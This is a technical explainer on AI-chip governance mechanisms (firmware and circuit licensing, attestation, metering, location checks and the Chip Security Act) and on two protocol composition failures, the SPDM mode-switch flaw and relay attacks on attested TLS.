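A computer can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that a physical device satisfies them. In Canetti's framework, each machine runs its program exactly and reveals only what the model allows. To model side-channel leaks or temporary failures, designers have to add special instructions that the adversary uses to corrupt a machine. If they leave out a leak, neither the proof nor the composition theorem covers it.

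For example, a proof might show that an attested processor keeps a key secret from a malicious operating system. In Plundervolt, the operating system lowered the processor's voltage and caused errors inside the protected area. An ordinary model doesn't include voltage or calculation errors, so the attack is impossible in the model. Designers could extend the model by letting the adversary change the results of chosen calculations. They would then have to prove the protocol secure against those changes, or show that the hardware prevents them.

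## What do licensing, attestation and metering on AI chips each assume?

Composition theorems help only when designers know what each component assumes. For AI chips, those assumptions are spread across separate proposals, and most of the mechanisms have not been built yet.

One reason to want controls on AI chips is to enforce export restrictions. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the rules provide no way to confirm where a chip goes after its sale or who uses it. Some restricted chips kept reaching China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

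Another reason is to verify compliance with rules and agreements about AI training. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps in AI training. Regulators there and elsewhere rely on developers' own figures for how much computation they used. Countries that agreed to limit training would probably want stronger evidence from each other.

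### Licensing in firmware

With offline licensing, a chip runs fully only while it holds a valid signed license, which it can check without a network. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version for existing chips, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a stronger one for future chips. Both make the chip stop by default, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place.

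The 2024 design needs only a firmware update:

1. The chip starts up and confirms that the chipmaker signed its firmware.
2. It looks in its memory for a license, a small file containing a chip ID, a license ID and a number of clock cycles.
3. It checks that the chip ID is its own, that the license ID is higher than any it has used before, that the number of cycles is reasonable, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
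4. It records the license ID as used and adds the cycles to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another license.

Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use that up in just under eight days.

The design depends on two private keys staying secret. The regulator uses one to sign licenses, which the chip checks with a matching public key stored in its firmware. The chipmaker uses the other to sign the firmware, so anyone who obtained that key could sign firmware that ignores licenses. Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each license, so that one stolen key would not be enough to forge a license, but this would not protect the chipmaker's key.

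The chip also needs two records that its owner cannot return to an earlier state. One is the version number used for rollback protection, since older firmware without the license check still has a valid signature, as Microsoft's old boot managers did. The other is the record of used licenses. The chip has to keep this record in memory that cannot be reversed, such as fuses that change permanently, because an earlier copy of a signed record would also have a valid signature. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits, so regulators might have to issue fewer, larger licenses. Alternatively, the chip could request a new license each time it starts and include a random number in the request.

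Licensing also relies on attestation. When owners update chips they have already bought, the regulator needs evidence that the old firmware can no longer load. Petrie proposes a signed report of the version number. To prevent stockpiling, the regulator could also require attested proof that an owner has used its existing licenses before issuing it more.

### Licensing in the circuits

Petrie's 2025 design moves the check from firmware into thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a component the chip needs to work, such as part of its addition circuitry or a switch that routes data.

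A block's allowance is zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a license for that nonce, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working.

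This closely resembles the two-message protocol that Mittal and Thakkar analysed, with the block as the challenger, and it also assumes that the signing key is secret and the nonces are fresh. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 10⁻²⁵. That figure assumes a sound random number generator, which can be difficult to verify, so Petrie suggests that some blocks build nonces from a permanent counter instead.

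The main design avoids several of the firmware version's assumptions. The chip stores no secret that an attacker could extract. The firmware only relays nonces and licenses, so the blocks do not have to trust it. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

The two designs are also meant to stop different adversaries. Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version, but expects them to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The off-switch is mainly meant to stop a secret, well-funded group, perhaps with a billion dollars, that has hardware expertise and wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. A more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that possesses the chips.

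Chip owners also need protection, because every chip would stop permanently if someone destroyed all copies of the authority's private keys. Petrie therefore recommends backing up the keys in several places and issuing licenses that last for days, so that a network failure does not halt legitimate work. A milder scheme from the research organisation RAND, summarised by Ansari, would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires.

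### Attestation

Licensing controls whether a chip may run, while attestation gives someone else evidence of which chip it is and what firmware it has loaded. Much of the necessary hardware already exists. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses keys into each H100 during manufacture, and the chip accepts only signed firmware. It can then produce a signed report, which a TEE on the computer's main processor verifies. Nvidia's product brief, which Petrie quotes, adds that a separate security device checks the firmware before the chip starts and provides rollback protection. (Chips can exchange attestation reports through a protocol called SPDM.)

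As with any attestation, the verifier depends on the device key staying secret and the measurements being accurate. It also has to trust the chipmaker's list of genuine keys and know which firmware versions are safe, because a device can correctly report that it is running flawed firmware.

Firmware measurements also do not show what a chip has computed. A regulator might want proof, without seeing the model or its data, that a developer ran a certain safety test or that a training run stayed below a threshold. A TEE on the AI chip could in principle provide that proof, but Ansari rates it as needing more research and development for use in governance.

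Cloud companies already sell attestation to customers who do not want to trust the operator or other customers on the same machine. A government that uses it to enforce export rules may face a different adversary, an owner who can take the chip apart. Ansari thinks commercial attestation still falls well short of withstanding a state with physical access, but that the gap is narrowing. The paper argues for tamper evidence instead of perfect tamper-proofing, on the model of nuclear inspections. Under this standard, an owner might alter a chip but could not hide the change from an inspector, so the scheme works only if inspectors visit.

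### Metering

Both of Petrie's licensing designs contain a meter, but the two meters count different things. The firmware version counts clock cycles, which measure roughly how long a chip has been running. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. They do not measure how much arithmetic the chip did, since cycles also pass while a chip waits for data.

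Legal thresholds apply to the total FLOPs in a training run. A single chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second would take nearly 800 years to reach the EU's threshold. A regulator would have to add up readings from thousands of chips, and the total would be right only if it included every chip and counted each operation once.

Ansari compares three designs. One uses Petrie's small security blocks, whose redundancy is a strength because an attacker would have to defeat thousands of separate circuits. However, the blocks are spread across the chip with no single protective boundary, which is a weakness.

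The second, called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), puts one *guarantee processor* inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which monitors all instructions and data that enter or leave the AI chip. It could count FLOPs without double-counting, record fingerprints of the training data and enforce licenses that require the approval of several governments. If sensors detect a break-in, the enclosure erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much the monitoring would slow the chip down. FlexHEG's licenses would expire after a set time, so the processor would need a clock that the owner cannot turn back. Petrie's designs avoid this need by counting cycles or operations.

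The third design reuses performance counters, which the H100 already has for FLOPs, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips. This is the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari would use the counters for domestic rules where operators cooperate, and would use guarantee processors for international verification.

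On-chip metering as a whole is rated "requires R&D", the third of four readiness levels, which means it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips are in use.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) questions whether these functions belong on the AI chip. If the same chip runs and verifies the work, stronger security may delay or change the whole product, which chipmakers have commercial reasons to resist. Separate verification hardware would avoid that conflict but would still have to withstand attack. One expert interviewed for the paper said that security researchers had broken every hardware security module (a sealed device for storing keys) they had obtained. That is one person's account, but it is consistent with the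 long record of attacks on protected hardware.

### Location checks as a fourth layer

Location checks would probably join these three mechanisms, because export rules depend on where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance to the chip is at most

speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Relaying the challenge to a more distant chip only adds delay, so it cannot make that chip seem closer. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be congested. The method locates the signing key, so it relies on the key being inside the chip, as well as on the server's clock. Ansari reports an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years, and rates the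 software version as near-term. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says developers have demonstrated it on H100 chips.

### The assumptions side by side

The small security blocks serve as both a license check and a meter, so they have a single row.

| Mechanism | What it promises | Keys | Clock and counters | Firmware | Intended adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | The chip stops without a current license | Regulator's signing key; chipmaker's firmware key | Cycle counter; permanent record of used licenses | Chipmaker's, with rollback protection | Unapproved owners who do not alter chips physically |
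| Security blocks | Essential circuits stop without a current license; each block counts its operations | Authority's signing key; public key fixed in the circuits | Random number generator and allowance counter in each block | None that the blocks must trust | A well-funded secret group; ideally also a state |
| Attestation | A signed report shows which chip it is and what firmware it loaded | Device key inside the chip; chipmaker's list of genuine keys | Fresh nonce from the verifier; no clock | Start-up code that measures the rest accurately | A cloud operator or other customers; not yet a state with physical access |
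| Guarantee processor | Verifiable records of computation, and enforcement of rules | Keys inside the enclosure; governments' approval keys | Its own operation count; a clock for licenses that expire | The guarantee processor's own | A state that may open the hardware |
| Performance counters | A low-cost count of activity | None of their own; signed readings would need a device key | Existing counters | Chipmaker's, which controls access to the counters | None; operators must cooperate |
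| Location check | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Device key inside the chip | The server's clock | Code that answers challenges | Smugglers and resellers who cannot extract the key |

Four of the six rows rely on the chipmaker's firmware or start-up code, so they are not independent of each other.

### What exists in December 2026

Secure boot, attestation and performance counters are already in commercial AI chips. Licensing and tamper-resistant metering are still proposals, so there is no record of how they behave together in the field.

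Location reporting has advanced fastest. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and lets customers prove each chip's identity and location. On November 30, 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. The US Commerce Department uses the tool's records in its audits.

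Eight House members from both parties introduced the main legislation, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism must use techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law, which seems to exclude techniques still in research.

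The mechanism also does not have to be on the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article of November 12, lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals. "Attestation" here means a company's statement about its chips, not a cryptographic report from the chip itself. Rehman objects that the inspections the bill calls for are "periodic" and not random, so owners might be able to prepare for them.

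*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that an earlier draft of the act avoided suggesting mandatory kill switches and left performance throttling to a later study. The act therefore mainly concerns location and does not require the licensing or metering designs described above.

The act is now part of the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The House text came out on December 8, and Shepardson and Freifeld expected a vote as early as that week (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). On December 9, the Business Times described Congress as on track to pass the measures within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*,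 2026).

Bill Foster, a Democratic representative and former physicist who cosponsors the act, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill that would go further by also stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. He said that much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's chips. According to the MIT Technology Review article, Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that the company could meet the act's requirements, but "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about this.

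The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Fleet Intelligence weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least when owners cooperate, but it does not show that tracking works against smugglers, who have good reason to keep chips offline.

Nvidia has changed its position on tracking. In August 2025, it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that a location check needs no kill switch, and suggests that Nvidia resists both because it fears losing the trust of overseas customers. Nvidia's new tracking rule does not contradict its 2025 statement, since Fleet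 Intelligence reports where a chip is, while offline licensing would let someone other than the owner stop it.

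## How did a chip attestation protocol proved secure in parts fail as a whole?

The attestation already built into Nvidia's H100 uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets hardware components identify themselves, report their firmware and agree on keys. The Distributed Management Task Force (DMTF), whose members include Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Google and Huawei, publishes the standard. *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) reports that several other standards groups have adopted it, including the one for PCI, the usual connection between a processor and its graphics cards.

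Every SPDM conversation has a requester, which starts it, and a responder, which answers. The requester can ask for the responder's measurements, and the two can open a session, which is an encrypted channel with fresh keys. In 2023 researchers found a critical flaw in how sessions start, although they had proved that each way of starting one was secure by itself.

### SPDM inside a GPU

Confidential computing lets cloud customers run work inside TEEs so that the cloud company cannot read it. With an Nvidia H100 GPU, the customer's programs and the GPU's driver run in a TEE on the computer's main processor. The driver is the SPDM requester, and the responder runs on a control processor inside the GPU. The driver and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange because it crosses memory and wiring that the cloud company controls.

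Nvidia has published little about the details. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the design from driver code, patents and experiments. It lists 44 encryption keys, all of which the driver and GPU derive from the one secret that the SPDM session produces. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*, the driver also encrypts every later boot command, so "pretty much everything relies on SPDM".

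The session alone does not prove that the GPU is genuine. The driver's source code, Nvidia's *SPDM Object Module*, accepts any certificate chain during the handshake and leaves the check to a separate verifier program, which runs before the customer uses the GPU.

### Three ways to open a session

SPDM has three modes for agreeing on session keys:

| Mode | What the devices have beforehand | Source of the session keys | Proof of the requester's identity |
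|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Their own key pairs and certificates | Diffie-Hellman exchange | A signature, but only if the responder asks for one |
| Pre-shared public keys | Each other's public keys, installed during manufacture | Diffie-Hellman exchange | A signature, but only if the responder asks for one |
| Pre-shared symmetric key (PSK) | One secret key that both know | The shared secret | Knowledge of the secret, in every session |

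All three modes then use the same formula:

handshake secret = HMAC(fixed value, starting secret)

The protocol uses HMAC, a common type of MAC, to turn one secret into another. The starting secret is the result of the Diffie-Hellman exchange in the first two modes and the pre-shared key in the third. Each side derives a *finished key* from the handshake secret. The requester uses its finished key to compute a MAC over the transcript and sends that MAC in the message that closes the handshake.

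In PSK mode, a valid MAC identifies the sender, because only a device that knows the shared secret can derive the finished key. In certificate mode, anyone can carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange with the responder, so a valid MAC shows only that the sender took part in the exchange and saw the same messages.

### Proofs for one mode at a time

Before 2023, DMTF's public security analysis of SPDM was three pages on threats and mitigations. The designers of TLS 1.3, by contrast, had invited researchers to analyse drafts and fixed several potential flaws as a result. SPDM borrows heavily from TLS 1.3, but its transcripts and permitted message sequences are different and more complex, so the proofs about TLS do not apply to SPDM.

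Cremers, Dax and Naska used the Tamarin prover, a program for analysing protocols. The user writes a rule for each step a participant can take, and a lemma for each property the protocol should have. Tamarin checks the lemmas against every possible combination of steps, in any number of sessions, with an attacker who controls the network. If it finishes, it has either found an attack or proved that the model allows none.

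A complete model of SPDM seemed to be at the limit of what such tools could handle, so the researchers built smaller models with 22 to 41 rules each. They modelled each session mode, and attestation outside a session, separately. In these models they proved SPDM's main properties: requesters can be sure of the responder's identity and that its measurements arrive unaltered, mutual authentication works, and the handshake secret stays secret.

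These proofs were correct, but each modeled a device with a single session mode. In the PSK model, a responder could receive a closing PSK handshake message only after an opening one. A real responder may support several modes at once.

### The mode switch

Cremers, Dax and Naska put all the modes into one model in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024). When they tried to prove mutual authentication for PSK mode, Tamarin found a counterexample in which a responder completes a PSK handshake with an attacker who does not know the pre-shared key.

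The attacker opens a session in certificate mode, which anyone may do. The responder carries out the Diffie-Hellman exchange, derives the handshake secret and finished key, and stores them. The attacker then ends the handshake with PSK mode's final message instead of certificate mode's. The responder checks that message's MAC with the stored finished key, and the check succeeds because the attacker took part in the exchange that produced the key. But the responder applies the rules of PSK mode, under which a valid MAC means that the sender knows the shared secret, so it accepts the attacker as an authenticated partner.

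The transcript check did not catch this, even though the two sides had never exchanged PSK mode's opening messages. The responder built the PSK transcript only from PSK messages and left the missing ones blank, so the MAC did not cover the certificate-mode exchange that had produced its key.

According to Cremers and colleagues, the failure occurred because the responder did not track which mode it was in and stored the keys for both modes in the same place. In SPDM 1.2, keys from different modes do differ in practice, because the transcript used to derive each key includes the type of the opening request. This form of domain separation could not prevent the failure, because the responder never derived a PSK key. It took a certificate-mode key from storage and treated it as a PSK key.

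In FREAK, TLS clients similarly accepted a message that belonged to another mode. FREAK exposed a victim's traffic, while the mode switch lets an attacker impersonate a trusted requester. The switch does not let a device misreport its firmware, because the device, not the verifier, accepts the false identity. The damage depends on what the device allows authenticated partners to do.

### A flaw in the standard or in the software?

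DMTF maintains libspdm, a reference implementation of SPDM that other developers can build on. Cremers and colleagues carried out the attack on version 2.3.1 (January 2023) and confirmed that the flaw went back to version 1.0.0 (December 2021). They reported it to DMTF, which released a patch about two months later. The flaw became public in May 2023 as CVE-2023-31127. OSV's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives it a severity of 9.0 out of 10, or critical. The score is for an attacker on the same local network or an equivalent connection, with basic access rights.

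According to NVD's *CVE-2023-31127 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the SPDM specification "does not contain this vulnerability", which would make this an ordinary bug in libspdm and not a composition failure. But Cremers and colleagues checked the text of the standard and concluded that versions 1.1 to 1.2.1 allowed the switch.

The evidence favours the researchers. SPDM 1.2 described typical message flows and conditions for individual messages, but it had no explicit state machine, a full account of which message may follow which. DMTF also added a check of the mode to version 1.3 of the specification. A second implementation, written in Rust, had the same flaw, but this is weaker evidence because its developers based it on libspdm and may have copied the mistake.

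### Recording the mode

The fix requires a handshake to end in the mode in which it began. The responder records whether the session started with a pre-shared key (PSK). It accepts PSK mode's closing message only in sessions that did, and the other modes' closing message only in sessions that did not. The change to libspdm was small because the software already had a variable for this, though mainly the requester used it.

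Storing each mode's keys separately would also have prevented the attack, provided that the responder stopped when it found no key. Cremers and colleagues considered this less thorough than separating everything the responder stores about each mode.

They added the new rule to their model and proved all the main properties for the three modes together. Within the model, the proof rules out mode switches and every other cross-protocol attack. It assumes the cryptography is unbreakable, as Tamarin models generally do, and covers the corrected design, not the code in any particular device.

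The researchers still saw risks in features that the repair did not change. A record of whether a session uses a pre-shared key does not distinguish certificates from pre-shared public keys, so they recommended recording the exact mode. Devices with little memory may also store certificates from different connections in one place, which could allow a variant of the attack between the certificate and pre-shared public key modes.

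SPDM also lets manufacturers define their own messages, with few restrictions. Cremers and colleagues warn that a badly designed message could break most of the protocol's guarantees. If a chipmaker sent licenses or meter readings over SPDM, it would probably have to define its own messages, and the existing proofs would not cover them.

### The cost of modelling the whole protocol

The complete model took three to four person-months of work, even though the researchers started from their earlier models. Of its 42 lemmas, 13 express the main security properties, 14 help Tamarin find the proofs, and 15 check that the model behaves like the real protocol.

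| | Separate models | Complete model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 22 to 41 | 71 |
| Lines of code | 804 to 1,798 | 3,768 |
| Steps in the proof of mutual authentication | 53 (certificate mode) | 261 |

Computing time was less of an obstacle. Once the model and helper lemmas were ready, Tamarin proved all the main properties in under three hours on a large server. Finding the flaw was harder to automate. On its own, Tamarin got stuck in other parts of the search and had not found the attack after four hours. It found the attack only when the researchers guided the search by hand. They could then write a narrower lemma that lets Tamarin reproduce the attack automatically, which is useful for testing repairs.

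A composition theorem that extended the separate proofs to the whole protocol could have saved much of this work, but none of those available for this kind of model applied to SPDM. One requires the parts to use different cryptographic operations, but SPDM's modes all use HMAC. Two others hold only for simpler models. SPDM also fails to meet the conditions of one of these, and the other addresses a different kind of composition. Canetti's basic theorem would not have helped either, because it requires parts that share no state, and SPDM's modes shared stored keys. Tamarin also cannot reuse proofs from one model in another, so the researchers had to prove everything again.

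Even a model with all three modes could have missed the flaw. Some tools encourage users to describe each participant as a fixed sequence of steps. A user would naturally write PSK mode as a responder that receives the opening message, replies, and then waits for the closing message. In such a model, the closing message can only follow its own opening message, so the attack cannot occur. The researchers instead wrote a separate rule for each step and allowed the step whenever the standard's conditions were met. They suggest re-examining published models of large protocols, including those for Bluetooth and bank cards, for assumptions about message order that the standards do not enforce.

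### Which devices were exposed?

Cremers and colleagues demonstrated the attack between two software emulators, not on a chip. Of the implementations they could obtain, only libspdm and the Rust version supported PSK mode, and both were vulnerable.

According to the NVD entry, a device was at risk only if it acted as a responder, supported both Diffie-Hellman and PSK sessions, and required mutual authentication. A device was safe if it supported only a shorter form of PSK mode, in which the responder contributes nothing to the session key. That form needs no closing message, so an attacker has none to switch to.

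Nobody has shown that the flaw affected a GPU, and there are signs that it did not affect the H100. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes a session based on a Diffie-Hellman exchange, with certificates to prove the GPU's identity. Nvidia's driver allows one Diffie-Hellman session and no PSK sessions, but an attacker would use different software. The attack would need the responder inside the GPU to accept PSK messages, which is hard to check because the firmware is closed. The driver's code includes certificates for authenticating the driver to the GPU, so the H100 may meet the other two conditions.

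Nvidia may not use libspdm in its firmware. *NVIDIA* (2023), a technical paper from the software company AdaCore, describes a separate library that AdaCore and Nvidia built for Nvidia's chips. The library implements part of SPDM 1.1.0, a version that Cremers and colleagues consider affected, but it would not have the flaw if it leaves out PSK mode. Some Nvidia network devices are clearly safe from the flaw, because the commands that Nvidia (2025) lists for them cover attestation but not sessions.

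It may be possible to test directly whether the H100 supports pre-shared keys, without access to its firmware. At the start of every SPDM connection, both sides report which features they support, including pre-shared keys, so a requester could connect and check the GPU's response.

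## What goes wrong when attestation is joined to a connection or a second chip?

An attestation report does not protect data by itself. A hospital sending patient records to a protected program in the cloud also needs an encrypted connection, which must end at the machine that produced the report. If the program uses a GPU, the hospital also needs a report from the GPU attached to that machine.

Attested TLS combines a TLS connection with an attestation report. The report provides assurance about software and hardware that TLS alone does not (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*).

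### Before, during or after the handshake

The server can attest at different points:

| When the server attests | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | The server gets a report in advance and sends it in place of its certificate, as in Intel's RA-TLS | The report does not answer a fresh challenge from the client, so it may be out of date |
| During the handshake | The client sends a nonce, and the server includes a fresh report in its handshake messages | The server must produce the report before the keys for application data exist |
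| After the handshake | The two sides complete an ordinary handshake, then the server sends a report over the encrypted connection | The application must not use the connection until the client has checked the report |

Attesting during the handshake is convenient. Applications do not need to change, and the client knows the server's state as soon as the handshake ends, as Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) point out in their draft standard, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS)*.

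### Approved software on an unknown machine

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses RA-TLS and TLS-a, an IETF proposal that attests during the handshake. In both designs, the server sends an attestation report instead of a certificate. The report ties the software's measurements to a short-lived key, which the server uses to sign the handshake. The client never checks the server's name.

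In an e-mail to the IETF's TLS group, Sardar gives the example of a client connecting to www.deutsche-bank.de. The client learns from attestation that a genuine TEE is running the expected software, but not that the machine belongs to the bank. An attacker who controls the network can therefore divert the connection to any other machine that runs the same software in a TEE. This works even if attestation is perfect, because the report is true of the machine that sent it. These designs use attestation to replace server authentication, which it does not provide.

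An attacker who extracts the attestation key from one machine can impersonate any server that uses these designs, because they can sign reports with whatever measurements a client expects. The manufacturer can revoke the key only if it learns of the theft. A cloud company that broke into its own machine would have no reason to announce it. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that can forge valid reports from AMD's TEE for virtual machines.

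Sardar recommends using certificates and attestation together, so that an attacker would have to break the particular server it wants to impersonate rather than any TEE. But this remedy involves two keys, and the TLS message in which the server signs the handshake can prove possession of only one. Someone must also give a rented virtual machine its long-term identity and get the certified key into the TEE without exposing it to the cloud company. Sheffer and colleagues' draft avoids the two-key problem by requiring the attestation report to cover the certificate's key.

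### Relaying a genuine report

Restoring the server's name does not stop attackers from relaying reports. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) found that relaying still worked in a model where they had already fixed the diversion attack. In this attack, the client asks for proof that it is talking to a TEE. The attacker passes the request to a genuine TEE and returns the TEE's report as its own. The client accepts the report and encrypts its data for the attacker's machine.

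A nonce does not prevent this, because the genuine TEE answers the client's own nonce. The report must also contain something that ties it to the connection. TEE reports have room for a short value supplied by the software inside the TEE, and designers have tried several values to make this link. Sardar and colleagues tested four such values and three combinations with ProVerif, an automatic protocol prover similar to Tamarin, and found that none of the seven was sufficient.

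To compare them, the researchers defined three levels of binding, which follow the order in which TLS 1.3 derives its keys:

1. The report is tied to the secret from the Diffie-Hellman exchange.
2. The report is tied to the client's handshake key, which encrypts the client's later handshake messages.
3. The report is tied to the client's application key, which encrypts the data the client wants to protect.

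A design that reaches one level also reaches those below it. Only level 3 directly ties the report to the key that protects the client's data.

| Value in the report | Who used it | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta, originally | None |
| Separate attestation nonce from the client | None listed | None |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's hello | None listed | 1 |
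| Server's public key | None listed | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed | 1 |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry prototype and, later, Meta | None |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | An earlier version of the TLS-a draft | 1 |
| The researchers' own proposal | None listed | 2 |

These results come from the August 2026 version of the analysis by Sardar and colleagues. In March, Sardar (2026) reported in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that none of the seven reached even level 1. The model covers connections in which only the server authenticates itself, and leaves out handshakes based on pre-shared keys.

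The researchers' own proposal changes the message that the server signs but reaches only level 2. They suspect that level 3 is impossible during the handshake without further assumptions. TLS 1.3 derives the application keys from a transcript that includes the server's certificate message, and in TLS-a that message carries the report. To reach level 3, the report would therefore have to contain a value that depends on the report itself.

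### The products and the audit

The researchers told the first vendor about the flaw in October 2025. It became public in early 2026 as CVE-2026-33697, rated high severity at 7.5 out of 10. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), it affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. It also affects Cocos AI, whose developers responded with a post, *confidential-computing TLS and TEEs*, that acknowledges their design's limitations and sets out a plan to fix them.

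The security company Trail of Bits had already reviewed Meta's system and missed the relay attack. Sardar calls that review thorough but notes that it did not use formal methods, and argues that such reviews should. But the earlier formal analysis by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura had also missed the attack, because it checked different properties.

Sardar's e-mail also mentions a second, smaller clash. Cocos AI sends its attestation nonce in the SNI field of the ClientHello, as Contrast did before switching to ALPN. Carrying a nonce in these fields makes it harder to apply the strict checks that prevent attacks like ALPACA.

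In July 2026, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its prototype of TLS-a after declaring it vulnerable. The editors of the TLS-a draft withdrew it on July 23.

### The leaked key

Most of the affected products include the server's public key in the report. An attacker can relay such a report, but cannot complete the handshake without the matching private key. The relay attack therefore works only if the server's short-lived private key leaks, as Sardar acknowledges.

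Customers of these products paid for an assurance that TLS alone doesn't give, that their data would reach only approved software. An attacker who steals the server's private key defeats that assurance. The same theft defeats ordinary TLS, so these products are no weaker than TLS alone, but Sardar says that their attestation gives "a false sense of security".

The relay attack on these products is a weak example of a composition failure, because TLS already depends on the server's private key staying secret. Attestation reports that omit the public key are a clearer case of missing binding. Sheffer and colleagues explain that a machine without a TEE could then run the handshake with its own key and present a report from a genuine TEE.

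The likelihood of a TLS key leaking depends on how the TEE's software generates and handles it. On AMD's platform, firmware derives the attestation key from secrets built into the chip, but ordinary software inside the virtual machine usually generates the TLS key. If that software uses a poor source of randomness, or someone copies the virtual machine along with the state of its random number generator, an attacker may be able to predict the key. The attestation report would still be valid, because it does not show how the software generated the key or whether anyone else has it. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. They do not claim that this flaw broke any attested TLS product.

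Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, accepts the finding but considers the headlines exaggerated. Van Lare argues that the researchers broke one way of joining attestation to a connection, while the TEE hardware and remote attestation itself remain sound. In this account, the flaw arises because the server sends its report before the key it should be tied to exists. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative in which a verifier checks each TEE and gives a shared secret only to those that pass. The TEEs then use the secret to authenticate their connection, so an attacker without it gains nothing by relaying a report. But this approach also fails if a secret leaks from a TEE.

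### The dispute over the replacement draft

The IETF's SEAT working group is for combining attestation with secure connections. In January 2026, before TLS-a was withdrawn, its editors submitted a rewritten design to the group. They first replied to the relay attack in the e-mail thread *New Version Notification for draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation-00.txt* (2026). Yaron Sheffer said the new binding addressed the attack. Tirumaleswar Reddy, another editor, said that attesting either during or after the handshake could prevent relays, and that the group should evaluate both options.

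Their August version puts this value in the report:

binder = KDF(hash of the client's and server's hellos, hash of the server's public key)

KDF is a key derivation function, used here only to mix the inputs. Both sides contribute fresh values to the hellos, so neither can make two connections produce the same binder. Sheffer and colleagues argue that the binder resists relays as well as any value available after the handshake would. An eavesdropper can copy the public hellos but cannot complete the handshake without the private halves of the key exchange.

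Sardar and colleagues disagree. They argue that a report needs to include a value derived from a secret the client and server share, and this binder contains no such value. They say they have proved, with ProVerif and separately by hand, that the design does not reach level 3, and that several IETF participants have reproduced their results.

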